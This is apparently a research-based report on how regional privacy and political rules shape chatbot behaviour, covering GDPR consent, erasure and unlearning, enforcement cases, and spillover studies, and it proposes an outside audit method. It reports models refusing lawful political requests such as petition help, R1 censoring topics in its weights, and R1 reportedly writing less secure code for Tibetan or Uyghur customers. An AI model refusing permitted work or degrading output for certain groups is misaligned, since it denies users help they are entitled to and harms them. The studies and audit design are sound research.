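Whether a company needs consent to train on a chat can depend on what the user talked about. *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, a press release from Belgium's data regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, describes a November 2026 decision about an app for making custom chatbots. The regulator let the company train on ordinary chats without consent, partly because users can reasonably expect it. For chats that reveal a user's health, sexual orientation or religion, the company needed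 explicit consent and didn't have it. The company has four months to comply before it faces penalties of up to €2,000 a day.

Anyone who opens the app can see whether it asks for consent. But if the company asks only some users, or some decline, it also has to sort their chats by subject before training. If its filter misses a message in which a user mentions her insulin, the company trains on health data without permission and she never finds out.

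An app setting also can't protect people who don't use the app. AI agents that read a user's email see messages from friends who may not know the agent exists. Several companies had planned to train on such messages but dropped the plans after the Irish Data Protection Commission told them that this would violate the GDPR, according to the commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026).

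Companies comply with storage rules entirely through their infrastructure. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not keeping Russians' data in the country. The GDPR lets data leave Europe but requires safeguards, such as standard contract terms. A tester can look up the location of the server that answers her, but that server may only relay messages, and the company may keep backups elsewhere.

Limits on memory are easier to see. In June 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on free users' earlier chats. People in Europe had to switch this on, while people elsewhere who already used memory got it automatically. To check such a difference, a tester can mention an imaginary pet in one chat and ask about it in another. If ChatGPT's answer doesn't draw on the first chat, memory is probably off, but OpenAI may still have that chat on its servers. The test needs more than one account because, according to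 OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the available controls depend on the user's plan and account type.

Biometric law can lead a company to drop a feature, as it probably did with Google's photo editor. Meta's terms of use instead make its users partly responsible for complying with the law.

### What do privacy policies reveal?

Much data handling is hidden, so a company's privacy policy is often the main public evidence of it. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 AI providers in five countries, up to August 2025. The 74 versions come from only nine of the providers, because the researchers left out Google's and Meta's main policies, which cover each company's whole business.

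The researchers found old versions in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Software compared each version with the one before, sentence by sentence, and identified 3,463 additions, deletions and changes. Two of the researchers then sorted these by topic and agreed on 92.8% of them. Most edits concerned the data a company collects itself. Rules for particular regions or audiences were another frequent topic.

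Providers adapted to local law in three ways:

- **A separate policy.** OpenAI has one for Europe. The current version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, from August 2026, covers the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The company also has a Korea privacy policy.
- **A regional section.** Anthropic added a section for residents of Brazil to its general policy.
- **A supplementary document.** Meta published separate terms for its AI products in the United Kingdom.

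Meta's general AI terms also barred users from uploading images of people who live in Illinois or Texas unless they had the legal authority to consent for them. Meta has paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over face recognition in Illinois and $1.4 billion to settle one in Texas. The clause depends on where the person in the photo lives, which Meta usually can't know any better than xAI can. A user who uploads a picture of a crowd in Chicago probably doesn't know where everyone in it lives.

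Some providers now name fewer specific laws. OpenAI renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to California's privacy act with "local law". xAI changed "U.S. privacy laws" to "applicable privacy laws", and Mistral, a French provider, put European and Californian law under one general definition. Tao and colleagues describe these changes as a sign of a trend, but they give examples rather than a count.

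A company that words its policy generally doesn't have to rewrite it whenever another state passes a law. But a promise to follow "applicable laws" adds little, because the company has to follow them anyway. A user in Oregon also can't tell from that promise whether the company thinks Oregon's law covers her.

A company's policy may not describe its actual practice. Tao and colleagues found that xAI's and Alibaba's clauses on user feedback closely matched an earlier one from Anthropic, and they suspect copying. They note that copied text can contain details that don't match the product. Their study covers only documents, so it can't show how often this happens.

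### Three meanings of erasure

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the convicted murderer of two of his children. The answer included his full name and some true details of his life. According to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the Irish regulator now has the case.

People in the EU can ask a company to correct false data about them and, in some circumstances, to erase it. With a chatbot, "erase" can mean three things. Let *D* be the data a company trains on, *A*(*D*) the resulting weights, and *r* a record about the person.

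- To **delete the record**, the company changes *D* to *D* − *r*. It can still go on using the old weights, *A*(*D*).
- To **block the output**, the company leaves *D* and *A*(*D*) alone and adds a filter that withholds answers about the person.
- To **remove the information from the weights**, the company replaces *A*(*D*) with weights that behave like *A*(*D* − *r*), as if it had never trained on the record.

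Deleting a record works for an account or a saved chat, but it may not help the Norwegian, because ChatGPT made up the murders and there may be no record of them. A model can also fail to retain facts from its training data. For both reasons, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Models in the dark* that a company has to examine the model itself to find out what it holds about someone.

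A filter is cheap and fast, and it can apply only in certain places. The company could hide a claim from users in the EU and show it in Ohio, much as Google does with search results. But filters can affect the wrong people. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", whichever David Mayer they meant. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. People can also get around filters, and a copy of the model's weights doesn't include them.

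France's regulator, the CNIL, recommends robust filters around a model to prevent the processing of personal data. But filters leave the data in the model, so Graßhoff and colleagues consider them little more than an emergency response to an erasure request, for use when every other measure is disproportionate.

### Can a company remove someone from the weights?

The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the data, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Some legal scholars argue that a person can demand this because it is the only method with a proven guarantee, but the CNIL says a company may in principle refuse because of the cost. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* still gives people rights over both the training data and any model that isn't anonymous. A person in France may therefore have a right to erasure that the company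 can lawfully refuse to carry out in the model's weights.

*Unlearning* is a cheaper alternative that adjusts the existing weights. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, while approximate methods only suppress the data's influence and may leave traces. Either kind can make the model worse at other things, and the damage can grow quickly as the company removes more data. Someone who compares the model's answers before and after unlearning may also be able to reconstruct the removed data.

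Testing whether a model has unlearned information is also difficult. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) notes that carefully designed prompts can make a model reproduce information that was supposedly deleted. But *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that some tests give the model so much new information that they may teach it the facts again. If the model then produces a fact, the tester can't tell whether it had remained in the weights.

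Suppose the company does manage to erase the data. If it runs the model only on its own servers, it only has to update one copy. If it has given the model to a few business partners, it must try to notify them of the erasure and, in the CNIL's view, send them the new version. If it has published the weights, it has to take reasonable steps to inform others, but it can't reach everyone. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and many have built new models from them. Graßhoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because a person who wants to be erased from them usually doesn't know they exist.

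### How do companies answer erasure requests now?

In 2024, noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date and said it was impossible to correct, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024).

OpenAI now has a request form for such cases. Under some privacy laws, including the GDPR, people can ask it to stop certain information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, for example because it is inaccurate or excessive. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* notes that people sometimes call this an "erasure" request. But the company offers to change only the output, which it could do with a filter alone.

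The form is separate from the one for deleting an account, according to BGR's *Here's How To Delete Your Personal Data From ChatGPT*. Users usually have to choose their country of residence, so the right depends on where they say they live. In the versions of its policy that Tao and colleagues studied, xAI promised reasonable efforts to correct inaccurate answers but warned that this might not be feasible.

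OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company completed 739,248 of them (98.3%) "in whole or in part". These figures suggest that OpenAI handles routine deletion at scale, but a request counts as completed even if OpenAI fulfilled only part of it.

Companies in general struggle with ordinary deletion. In 2025, 32 European regulators examined how organizations handle erasure requests, and many found missing or incomplete procedures, according to TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026).

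A regulator can punish a bad reply without proving that the company kept the data. In July 2024, Vinted, a marketplace for used clothes, was fined €2,385,276 for inadequate replies to people who had asked for erasure, according to a Lithuanian decision on an erasure complaint published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026). The regulator did not find a violation of the right to erasure. Because the case concerns a marketplace, it doesn't settle what a chatbot company must do to its model's weights. The reply still matters as evidence, since the person who made the request has a copy of it.

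### When did companies restore what they had withheld?

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes several cases in which European regulators made companies change or stop something.

| Case | What changed | Could users see it in the product? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy after an order to stop processing their data | Yes | It returned after about four weeks with a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check |
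| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Meta paused plans to train on Europeans' public posts | No | It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards |
| Grok's training, 2024 | X stopped using Europeans' public posts to train Grok | No | X agreed to make the change permanent |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | The regulator banned the Chinese chatbot | Yes, the app left Italian app stores | The ban was still in force in March 2026 |

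In the two cases where a company restored what it had withheld, it had first changed how it treated people's data and had not paid a fine. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, long after ChatGPT had returned, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome, annulled the fine in March.

The court's reason was that the wrong regulator had imposed it. Under the GDPR, a company established in only one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Italy's regulator opened its case in January 2024, and the Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary three weeks later. The court held that Italy should then have transferred the case to Ireland, even though the alleged violations had happened earlier. So even when the GDPR protects a user because of where she is, the regulator that enforces it depends on where the company is established.

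According to the forum's article, the Italian fine is the only final decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period. Poland's regulator said in May 2025 that its own decision was weeks away (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*), but none had appeared by March 2026.

### What can a tester check?

The table first lists questions that an outside tester can answer, then those that need a company's records, and finally those that no current method answers well.

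| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the app offer a consent box, an opt-out or a memory setting here? | Accounts opened in that place |
| Has the company switched a feature off here? | The same test in two places |
| Does the chatbot still repeat a false claim about someone? | Many questions in different words |
| Does the company answer deletion requests on time? | A real request and the reply |
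| Did the company delete the record and its backups? | Databases and deletion logs |
| Where does the company keep the data? | Server records and hosting contracts |
| Who has read the chats? | Access logs and contracts with outside firms |
| Did the company leave opted-out chats out of training? | Records of the training data |
| Do the weights still contain someone's data? | No reliable method |
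| Do other people's copies and derivatives contain it? | No reliable method |

In September, it became news that OpenAI pays contractors, reportedly hundreds of them, to read real ChatGPT conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). A tester could have asked ChatGPT thousands of questions without discovering this, because a reply looks the same whether or not a person reads it later. Google's privacy notice for Gemini warns users about human reviewers, but the warning doesn't show which chats they read.

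Outsiders can try to test whether a company trains on chats after a user opts out. They could put made-up facts into opted-out chats, such as that an imaginary lighthouse keeper had 41 geese, and ask the next model about them. If the model answers correctly, the company almost certainly trained on the chats, provided that the tester kept the facts out of every other source and turned memory off.

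Failing to find the planted facts is much weaker evidence than finding them. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of memorizing a fact that appears in only one of its training chats, and a tester plants 20 such facts. Even if the company trained on all of them, and the chances are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the model memorized none. With 100 planted facts, that falls to 0.6%, but only if the 5% is right, and an outsider has no good way to measure it.

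## How do rules and signals meant for one place affect behavior elsewhere?

A local rule can work as intended for the users it covers and still change the responses other people get. Developers put the rule, or the location signal that selects it, into a system that also writes stories, discusses other countries and produces code. Researchers have found four kinds of spillover.

| Where the effect spreads | Example |
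|---|---|
| Unrelated answers | A user in Kiribati asks for a metaphor about time and gets one about Kiribati |
| Users elsewhere | Someone in Toronto can't get help with a petition because it concerns a Chinese city |
| Other languages | A Taiwanese student gets more of Beijing's point of view in Chinese than in English |
| Other tasks | A programmer gets less secure code because the customer is in Tibet |

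### Unrelated answers

If the system prompt contains a line such as "the user is in Kiribati", the model reads it before every request, including requests that have nothing to do with the law. Col and Chan measured how often models then name the country for no reason. They gave five models 100 open-ended requests for each of 193 countries and calculated two rates:

λ₀ = average of I(f(x), loc)

λ_c = average of I(f(x, c), loc)

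Here *x* is a request that doesn't call for a location, *c* is the text that states the user's country, *loc* is that country, and *f* is the model's answer. *I* is 1 if the answer names the country and 0 otherwise. A model that used the location only where it mattered would keep both rates close to zero.

The table shows λ_c for three ways of stating the location.

| Model | Profile placed before the request | System prompt | Both |
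|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

Without a location, no model's rate of needless country mentions was above 0.04%. Llama named the country in 8 of 19,300 answers without a location and in 6,121 when the location was in both the system prompt and the profile. For most of the models, putting the location in the system prompt caused fewer needless mentions than putting it in the profile, but the reverse was true for GPT-5-nano, so a developer has to test each model. The effect also varied by region. With the location in the system prompt, Claude named countries in Oceania 1.62 times as often as the global average and countries in Asia 0.75 times as often.

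These rates could be too high, because the system prompt that stated the location also told the model to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged it to add local details. They could also be too low, because the software looked only for the country's name or the longer words in it, and would miss an answer that mentioned Bishkek but not Kyrgyzstan.

Col and Chan also kept the profile but entered the country as "Unknown". Llama then used that word in up to 2.86% of its answers, and some models wrote phrases such as "in the kingdom of Unknown". Col and Chan report an increase of up to 72 times the baseline, but the comparison is shaky because the baseline counts country names, while this test counts the word "Unknown", which may also appear in ordinary writing. A developer who doesn't know the user's country should still leave the country line out, because a model may treat the placeholder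 as a real place.

Col and Chan tried to remove the location bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on examples that paired every country with the same neutral answer. Llama's bias rate went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%, changes small enough to be chance. Col and Chan conclude that lightweight training can't remove the bias, but they tested only one such method, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. A heavier method might do better.

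Col and Chan counted place names, and a needless mention of Kiribati does little harm. They did not test whether local laws also affect responses where they are irrelevant. For example, a model that knows the user is in Ohio might add a warning about the drinking age to a short story set in a Paris bar. Researchers could measure this kind of spillover with the same method.

### Users elsewhere

A model can also apply a restriction because of the place a request is about, wherever the user is. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested models on 72 lawful, nonviolent political requests, such as one for help organizing a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the city names and the name of the government. The table shows how often models refused the English versions.

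| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi K2.6, for example, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the cities to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

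The researchers supplied no location signal, so the trigger was the subject of the request, not the user's location. In the notation for conditional rules, the models' behavior changed with *q*, the request, although a country's law normally depends on *j*, the user's jurisdiction. A researcher in Toronto who asks about the petition can therefore get the same refusal as an organizer in Shanghai. The requests did begin "I am an ordinary citizen", so a model might have inferred that the user lived in the city named, but an inference based on the subject would also be wrong for the researcher in Toronto.

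For most users outside China, the 24.0% may matter more than the 86.1%. The Chinese-developed models refused nearly a quarter of requests about places such as Lyon, Chicago and Melbourne, where the activity is lawful and China has no jurisdiction. The American models refused none of these requests.

The refusals also depended on the kind of activity. Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of requests to organize people and 32.6% of requests that involved no organizing. Even when the organizing supported the government, they refused 53.7% of requests. The researchers note that this resembles censorship on the Chinese internet, which earlier studies found to target collective action more than criticism.

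The models also refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing collective action. When asked to classify such criticism rather than help with it, three of the four models correctly labeled it as non-organizing 95.2% of the time, so an inability to recognize the difference doesn't explain the refusals. A developer who wanted a narrower restriction could therefore probably build one with the same models.

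The study doesn't prove that Chinese regulation caused any of this, because models from different countries also differ in training data, design and safety training. The American models were more cautious about China too, though the effect was smaller. In a separate comparison of harmful requests, the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for nonpolitical ones. But about a quarter of the possible ways to reassign the models to the two groups gave a gap at least that large, and the gap vanished when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

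### Censorship in DeepSeek's weights

The researchers who compared the petition requests couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the models' weights, in which case every copy would have them, or from filters on the companies' servers. Other researchers have looked for the source of such refusals in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with weights that anyone can download.

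Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1 still censors its answers when people run it themselves. They asked R1 30 questions on each of 96 topics that are sensitive in China, and it censored all 30 answers on 66 of them. In a larger set of 10,030 questions that R1 censored but other models answered, 97.3% of R1's answers were formulaic statements favorable to China, and 2.7% were refusals. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step in these cases.

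The security company CrowdStrike also ran R1's weights itself, without DeepSeek's app or servers. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 often planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then declined to write it. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

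DeepSeek's own service adds another layer of filtering. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent 646 sensitive topics in Chinese to R1 through the company's official API. Twelve (1.9%) got no answer, and four of those returned an error message about risky content. For another 72 (11.1%), R1's reasoning contained key words from the topic, but its answer contained none.

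These rates are far lower than those in *R1dacted*, partly because the two teams counted different things. Naseh and colleagues would count a patriotic statement about Taiwan as censored, but Qiu and colleagues would not, because the statement contains the word "Taiwan".

A model trained on R1's answers mostly doesn't pick up R1's censorship, though a copy of R1's weights does carry it. DeepSeek trained six smaller models, versions of Qwen and Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues gave these models the same 10,030 questions, and the models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the answers. The study found heavy censorship in R1 itself, but Qiu and colleagues cite it as finding heavy censorship in the smaller models.

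R1 is nearly two years old, and these results don't show how DeepSeek's current models behave. People can still run the old weights, though.

### Other languages

A user's language is a poor guide to which law applies, but it can change how much of a country's official position appears in an answer. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that can read images, using photographs and questions on subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. An AI judge marked an answer as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's account, for example by describing the man who blocked a column of tanks in 1989 as part of a military parade.

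| Models | State-aligned answers in Chinese | State-aligned answers in English |
|---|---|---|
| Seven developed in China | 18.7% | 7.1% |
| Two developed elsewhere | 6.4% | 1.6% |

These figures are probably too low, since the judge found only 44% of the state-aligned answers that at least two of three human experts identified in a sample. Every model gave state-aligned answers more often in Chinese, including Meta's Llama and Pixtral, from the French company Mistral. Neither company has an obvious legal reason to favor Beijing's account in Chinese, so the models' training text is a likelier cause than a deliberate rule. Either cause would affect Chinese speakers in Singapore or Vancouver in the same way.

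The petition experiment also gave different results in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies was about 20 percentage points, compared with about 62 in English. The models deflected in 23.0% of their Chinese answers and 2.2% of their English ones, for example by sending the user to official channels without saying no. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English. The Chinese results come from AI reviewers and are still preliminary.

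Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions and found that R1 censored 99.6% of its answers in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They had kept only questions that R1 censored in English, so the English rate is 100% by design and isn't evidence that R1 is stricter in English than in Chinese.

Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found that some Chinese models did worse on questions about Taiwan in English than in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions in both languages. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid Beijing's terms, so even a neutral account of the dispute could fail. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. GPT-4o passed eight in Chinese and ten in English.

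The evidence is too thin to support Ko's suggestion that DeepSeek's developers may have tuned their model to spread propaganda abroad, because the difference between languages comes from four questions. Ko's test gives a p-value of 0.046, but it is an approximation meant for larger samples, and the exact version gives 0.125. Ko also counts 15 of the 17 models as biased by language, although five had the same score in both languages.

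Together, these studies show that language affects how strictly a model applies a restriction, but they don't show that a restriction is always stricter in the language of the country it comes from. A developer who tests a rule about China in English can't assume that the result holds in Chinese.

### Other tasks

Political restrictions can also disrupt ordinary work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that, when asked questions about company reports, eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 attempts (0.08%), while no other model refused any. The refusals were rare but concentrated. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An analyst using one of these models to cover Moutai would run into refusals repeatedly. Mentions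 of the Hong Kong protests also led to refusals, even in reports from companies outside China.

Naseh and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment that a narrow restriction can spread beyond its topic. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and up to 30 censored answers about Taiwan. With all 30, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). It also censored more answers on other topics sensitive in China. On biology, chemistry and physics questions, it more often answered without reasoning first, though those answers weren't necessarily wrong.

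Standard tests would have given the developer little warning. With no censored examples, the model scored 84.6% on 500 math problems, and with 30 it scored 81.2%. Its scores on two other reasoning tests rose slightly.

The most alarming claim is that political terms make a model write insecure code more often. CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer in the system prompt. The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% with no sensitive terms to 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline, while the absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

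In a second test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a community of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws each time. The flaws were less severe when it asked for a football fan club's site.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* on the legal and security site Lawfare, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most extreme results. CrowdStrike didn't publish the rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or customers in Tibet other than the control system, and Uren assumed that those rates were less striking.

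The numbers support his suspicion. CrowdStrike tested 121 descriptions, each with 50 tasks repeated five times, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable answers out of 250. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, all the answers were independent, and none of the descriptions had any real effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large for one or two of the other 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, which would be much harder to attribute to chance. Publishing the rates for all 121 descriptions would show whether CrowdStrike's claim is true.

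*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether harmless context affects code security by asking models for code with and without details from eight sectors, such as healthcare and nuclear power. Automated checkers flagged 14.0% of the code from plain requests and 11.4% of the code from requests with sector details, a difference that could be chance. The choice of model had a more consistent effect. Extra context alone therefore doesn't usually make code less secure, so it probably wouldn't explain CrowdStrike's result, if that result is real. But the study tested no political terms, and R1 produced code for only 43% of the requests.

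CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the government's line may have taught it to associate certain groups with something negative, which then affected its work for them. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause.

A smaller model, made by training Llama on R1's answers, complicates this explanation. CrowdStrike found that it often showed even stronger bias in its code, but Naseh and colleagues found that it censored only 0.15% of their questions. If both results hold, a model can lose nearly all of its visible censorship and still write worse code for certain customers. Alternatively, the bias in the code may be unrelated to the censorship.

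### Remedies

The simplest way to prevent needless place names is to keep the user's location out of the model's prompt and apply the local rule with ordinary code. Without a location, the models in Col and Chan's test almost never named the country. But a model without the location also can't account for a local law that the developer failed to anticipate, such as one that affects the wine at a birthday dinner.

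A developer could instead state the location and tell the model to use it only for legal rules and local information. Col and Chan deliberately left out such instructions, so their results don't show whether this would work, but testing it would take little effort.

Retraining can remove a restriction from a model's weights, but it can have side effects. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in its answers to their 10,030 questions. They also obtained uncensored answers from the original R1 and had GPT-4.1 compare the two models' answers for accuracy. It chose R1-1776's only 41.8% of the time. In one case, the reason it gave was that R1-1776 had wrongly described a dissident as a student leader of the 1989 protests. The researchers did not test whether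 the retraining changed the code that R1-1776 writes.

A drop in refusals doesn't prove that a restriction is gone. Yang and colleagues compared four generations of Qwen models that read images:

| Model | Refused | State-aligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The newest model refused about half as often as the oldest but gave the government's account almost seven times as often. The models also differ in size and design, so the change may not have been deliberate. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text. Two Qwen3.5 models never outright refused a sensitive question about China, but their answers got the highest possible score for steering the reader toward the government's position. The test was small, with 16 questions for the larger model.

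A newer version of a model can do better in both languages. On Ko's ten questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash passed six in Chinese and seven in English, while Gemini 3 Pro passed nine in Chinese and all ten in English. The gap stayed at one question. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, but so did the older GPT-4o Mini. With ten questions on one subject, the test can't show how far the improvement extends.

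CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they plan to use it, because general benchmarks can miss problems like these. A bank that analyzes Chinese companies could run its own reports through several models and, when one refuses a question, send it to another. That would deal with the Moutai questions, since a refusal is easy to detect. Switching models this way wouldn't catch a slanted summary or a security flaw, because the answer would look normal and the bank would have no reason to ask again.

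## How could an outside auditor test whether a local rule is followed?

An outside auditor sees only what users see: the app, its replies and any notices. That is enough to test a rule about content if the auditor compares replies across places and kinds of request.

Suppose a company has published its interpretation of the imaginary law against promoting same-sex relationships to the public. Inside the country, its chatbot should withhold material that advocates such relationships, tell the user that the law is the reason, and answer everything else in full. The audit should measure how often the chatbot fails to apply the law inside the country, and how often it wrongly applies it to other requests or to other users, such as those in a neighboring country with no such law.

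### Writing the test prompts

The auditor first splits the law into its elements. The company reads the law as covering a request only if the user wants advocacy, the subject is same-sex relationships, and the audience is the public. A restricted prompt meets all three conditions. A near-miss prompt fails one, so it remains legal. A control prompt has the same form but an unrelated subject.

| Kind | Prompt | Reason | Correct response inside the country |
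|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Write a speech for a Pride rally | Meets all three conditions | Withhold the speech and give the reason |
| Near miss | Write a history of Pride rallies for a newspaper | Not advocacy | Answer in full |
| Near miss | Write a toast for my brother's wedding to his boyfriend | Not for the public | Answer in full |
| Control | Write a speech for a rally to save a library | Different subject | Answer in full |

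Near-miss prompts can expose a filter that reacts to the word "Pride" whatever the user wants, and control prompts can reveal restrictions unrelated to this law, such as a general block on campaign speeches.

Before the test, two local lawyers should separately decide which prompts the rule covers, and the auditor should keep only the prompts they agree on. Otherwise, an apparent failure may just mean that the auditor and the company interpret a word in the rule, such as "promote", differently.

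An audit also needs enough controls. Qiu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics and 20 control topics unrelated to China. R1 dropped about 11% of the sensitive topics from its answers and none of the controls. But even if it dropped control topics at the same rate, there would be about a one in ten chance of it dropping none of the 20. The sensitive prompts also included the words "in China" but the controls did not, so the two sets differed in wording as well as topic.

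### Opening matched accounts

The accounts in the two countries should differ only in location, with the same subscription, stated age and settings, and with memory switched off. The prompts should be in the same language, because language alone can change an answer. If people in the two countries speak different languages, the auditor can send every prompt in both languages from both countries.

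Matching the location signals takes more work. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) describes how researchers made test accounts look American. They sent the traffic through residential proxies, which give a tester the IP address of a home internet connection, and matched each account's language and time zone to the proxy's location. They also checked that the browser wasn't revealing its real location in other ways.

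A chatbot company may also look at the user's payment card or phone number. An account with an IP address in the imaginary country and a card from the neighbor is poor evidence of how the chatbot treats residents. The auditor can avoid this by paying residents of each country to open the accounts.

Before the test, the auditor can use each account to ask the app for nearby shops. If the app lists shops in another country, it has misread the location. A correct answer is only partial evidence that the app will select the right legal rule, because it may use a different signal for that. If the app also misreads the location of real residents, the results should include its failures to apply the rule to them, but if it misreads only the proxies, the error comes from the audit.

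### Sending the prompts

An auditor should send each prompt from both countries at nearly the same time, so that the model is less likely to be updated between the two. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) built software that does something similar for *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, which compared chatbot apps with *APIs*, the programming interfaces through which developers reach the same models. The software opened a new chat in each app, prepared the same question in each, waited until every session was ready, and then submitted all the questions within seconds.

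The researchers asked each question five times and rotated the repeats among several accounts, in case a company treated one account differently. They also started each round with a clean browser. An auditor of a local rule could do the same and also randomize the order of the prompts, so that the restricted ones don't always come last.

This kind of testing is slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours, to respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. At that pace, 590 prompts of each kind would take about 35 hours in each country. Some apps are also hard to automate. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of chatbot memory, researchers logged in by hand before running their software, which had to type messages to the companion app Replika one character at a time.

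### Coding the answers

A simple count of refusals would miss partial help and deflections like those in the petition experiment, so the auditor needs several codes.

| Code | What the user gets | Example for the rally speech |
|---|---|---|
| Full help | Everything requested | A complete speech |
| Partial help | Some of it | A speech on tolerance that never mentions gay people |
| Deflection | Something else, without an open refusal | Advice to contact a community group |
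| Refusal | An open statement that the chatbot won't do it | "I can't help with that" |
| No answer | A blank reply or an error message | "Something went wrong" |

Coders should separately record whether the chatbot told the user that it had left something out, whether it gave the law as the reason, and whether that reason was true. A bare refusal obeys the imaginary law but breaks the company's promise to explain.

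The coders shouldn't know which country an answer came from, just as Wang and Suresh's annotator didn't know which model had written each answer. Notices make this harder, because wording like "the law in your country prohibits this" reveals the place. One person can cut the notices and replace place names before a second person codes the help each answer gives, and a third can code the notices. Two people should also code a sample independently so the auditor can report how often they agree.

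### Can an AI model do the coding?

AI judges are fast, but their verdicts can differ greatly from people's. For *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the app and the API. Two of the researchers, working together, and two AI models then judged which reply in each pair was more restricted. The table leaves out pairs in which they saw no difference.

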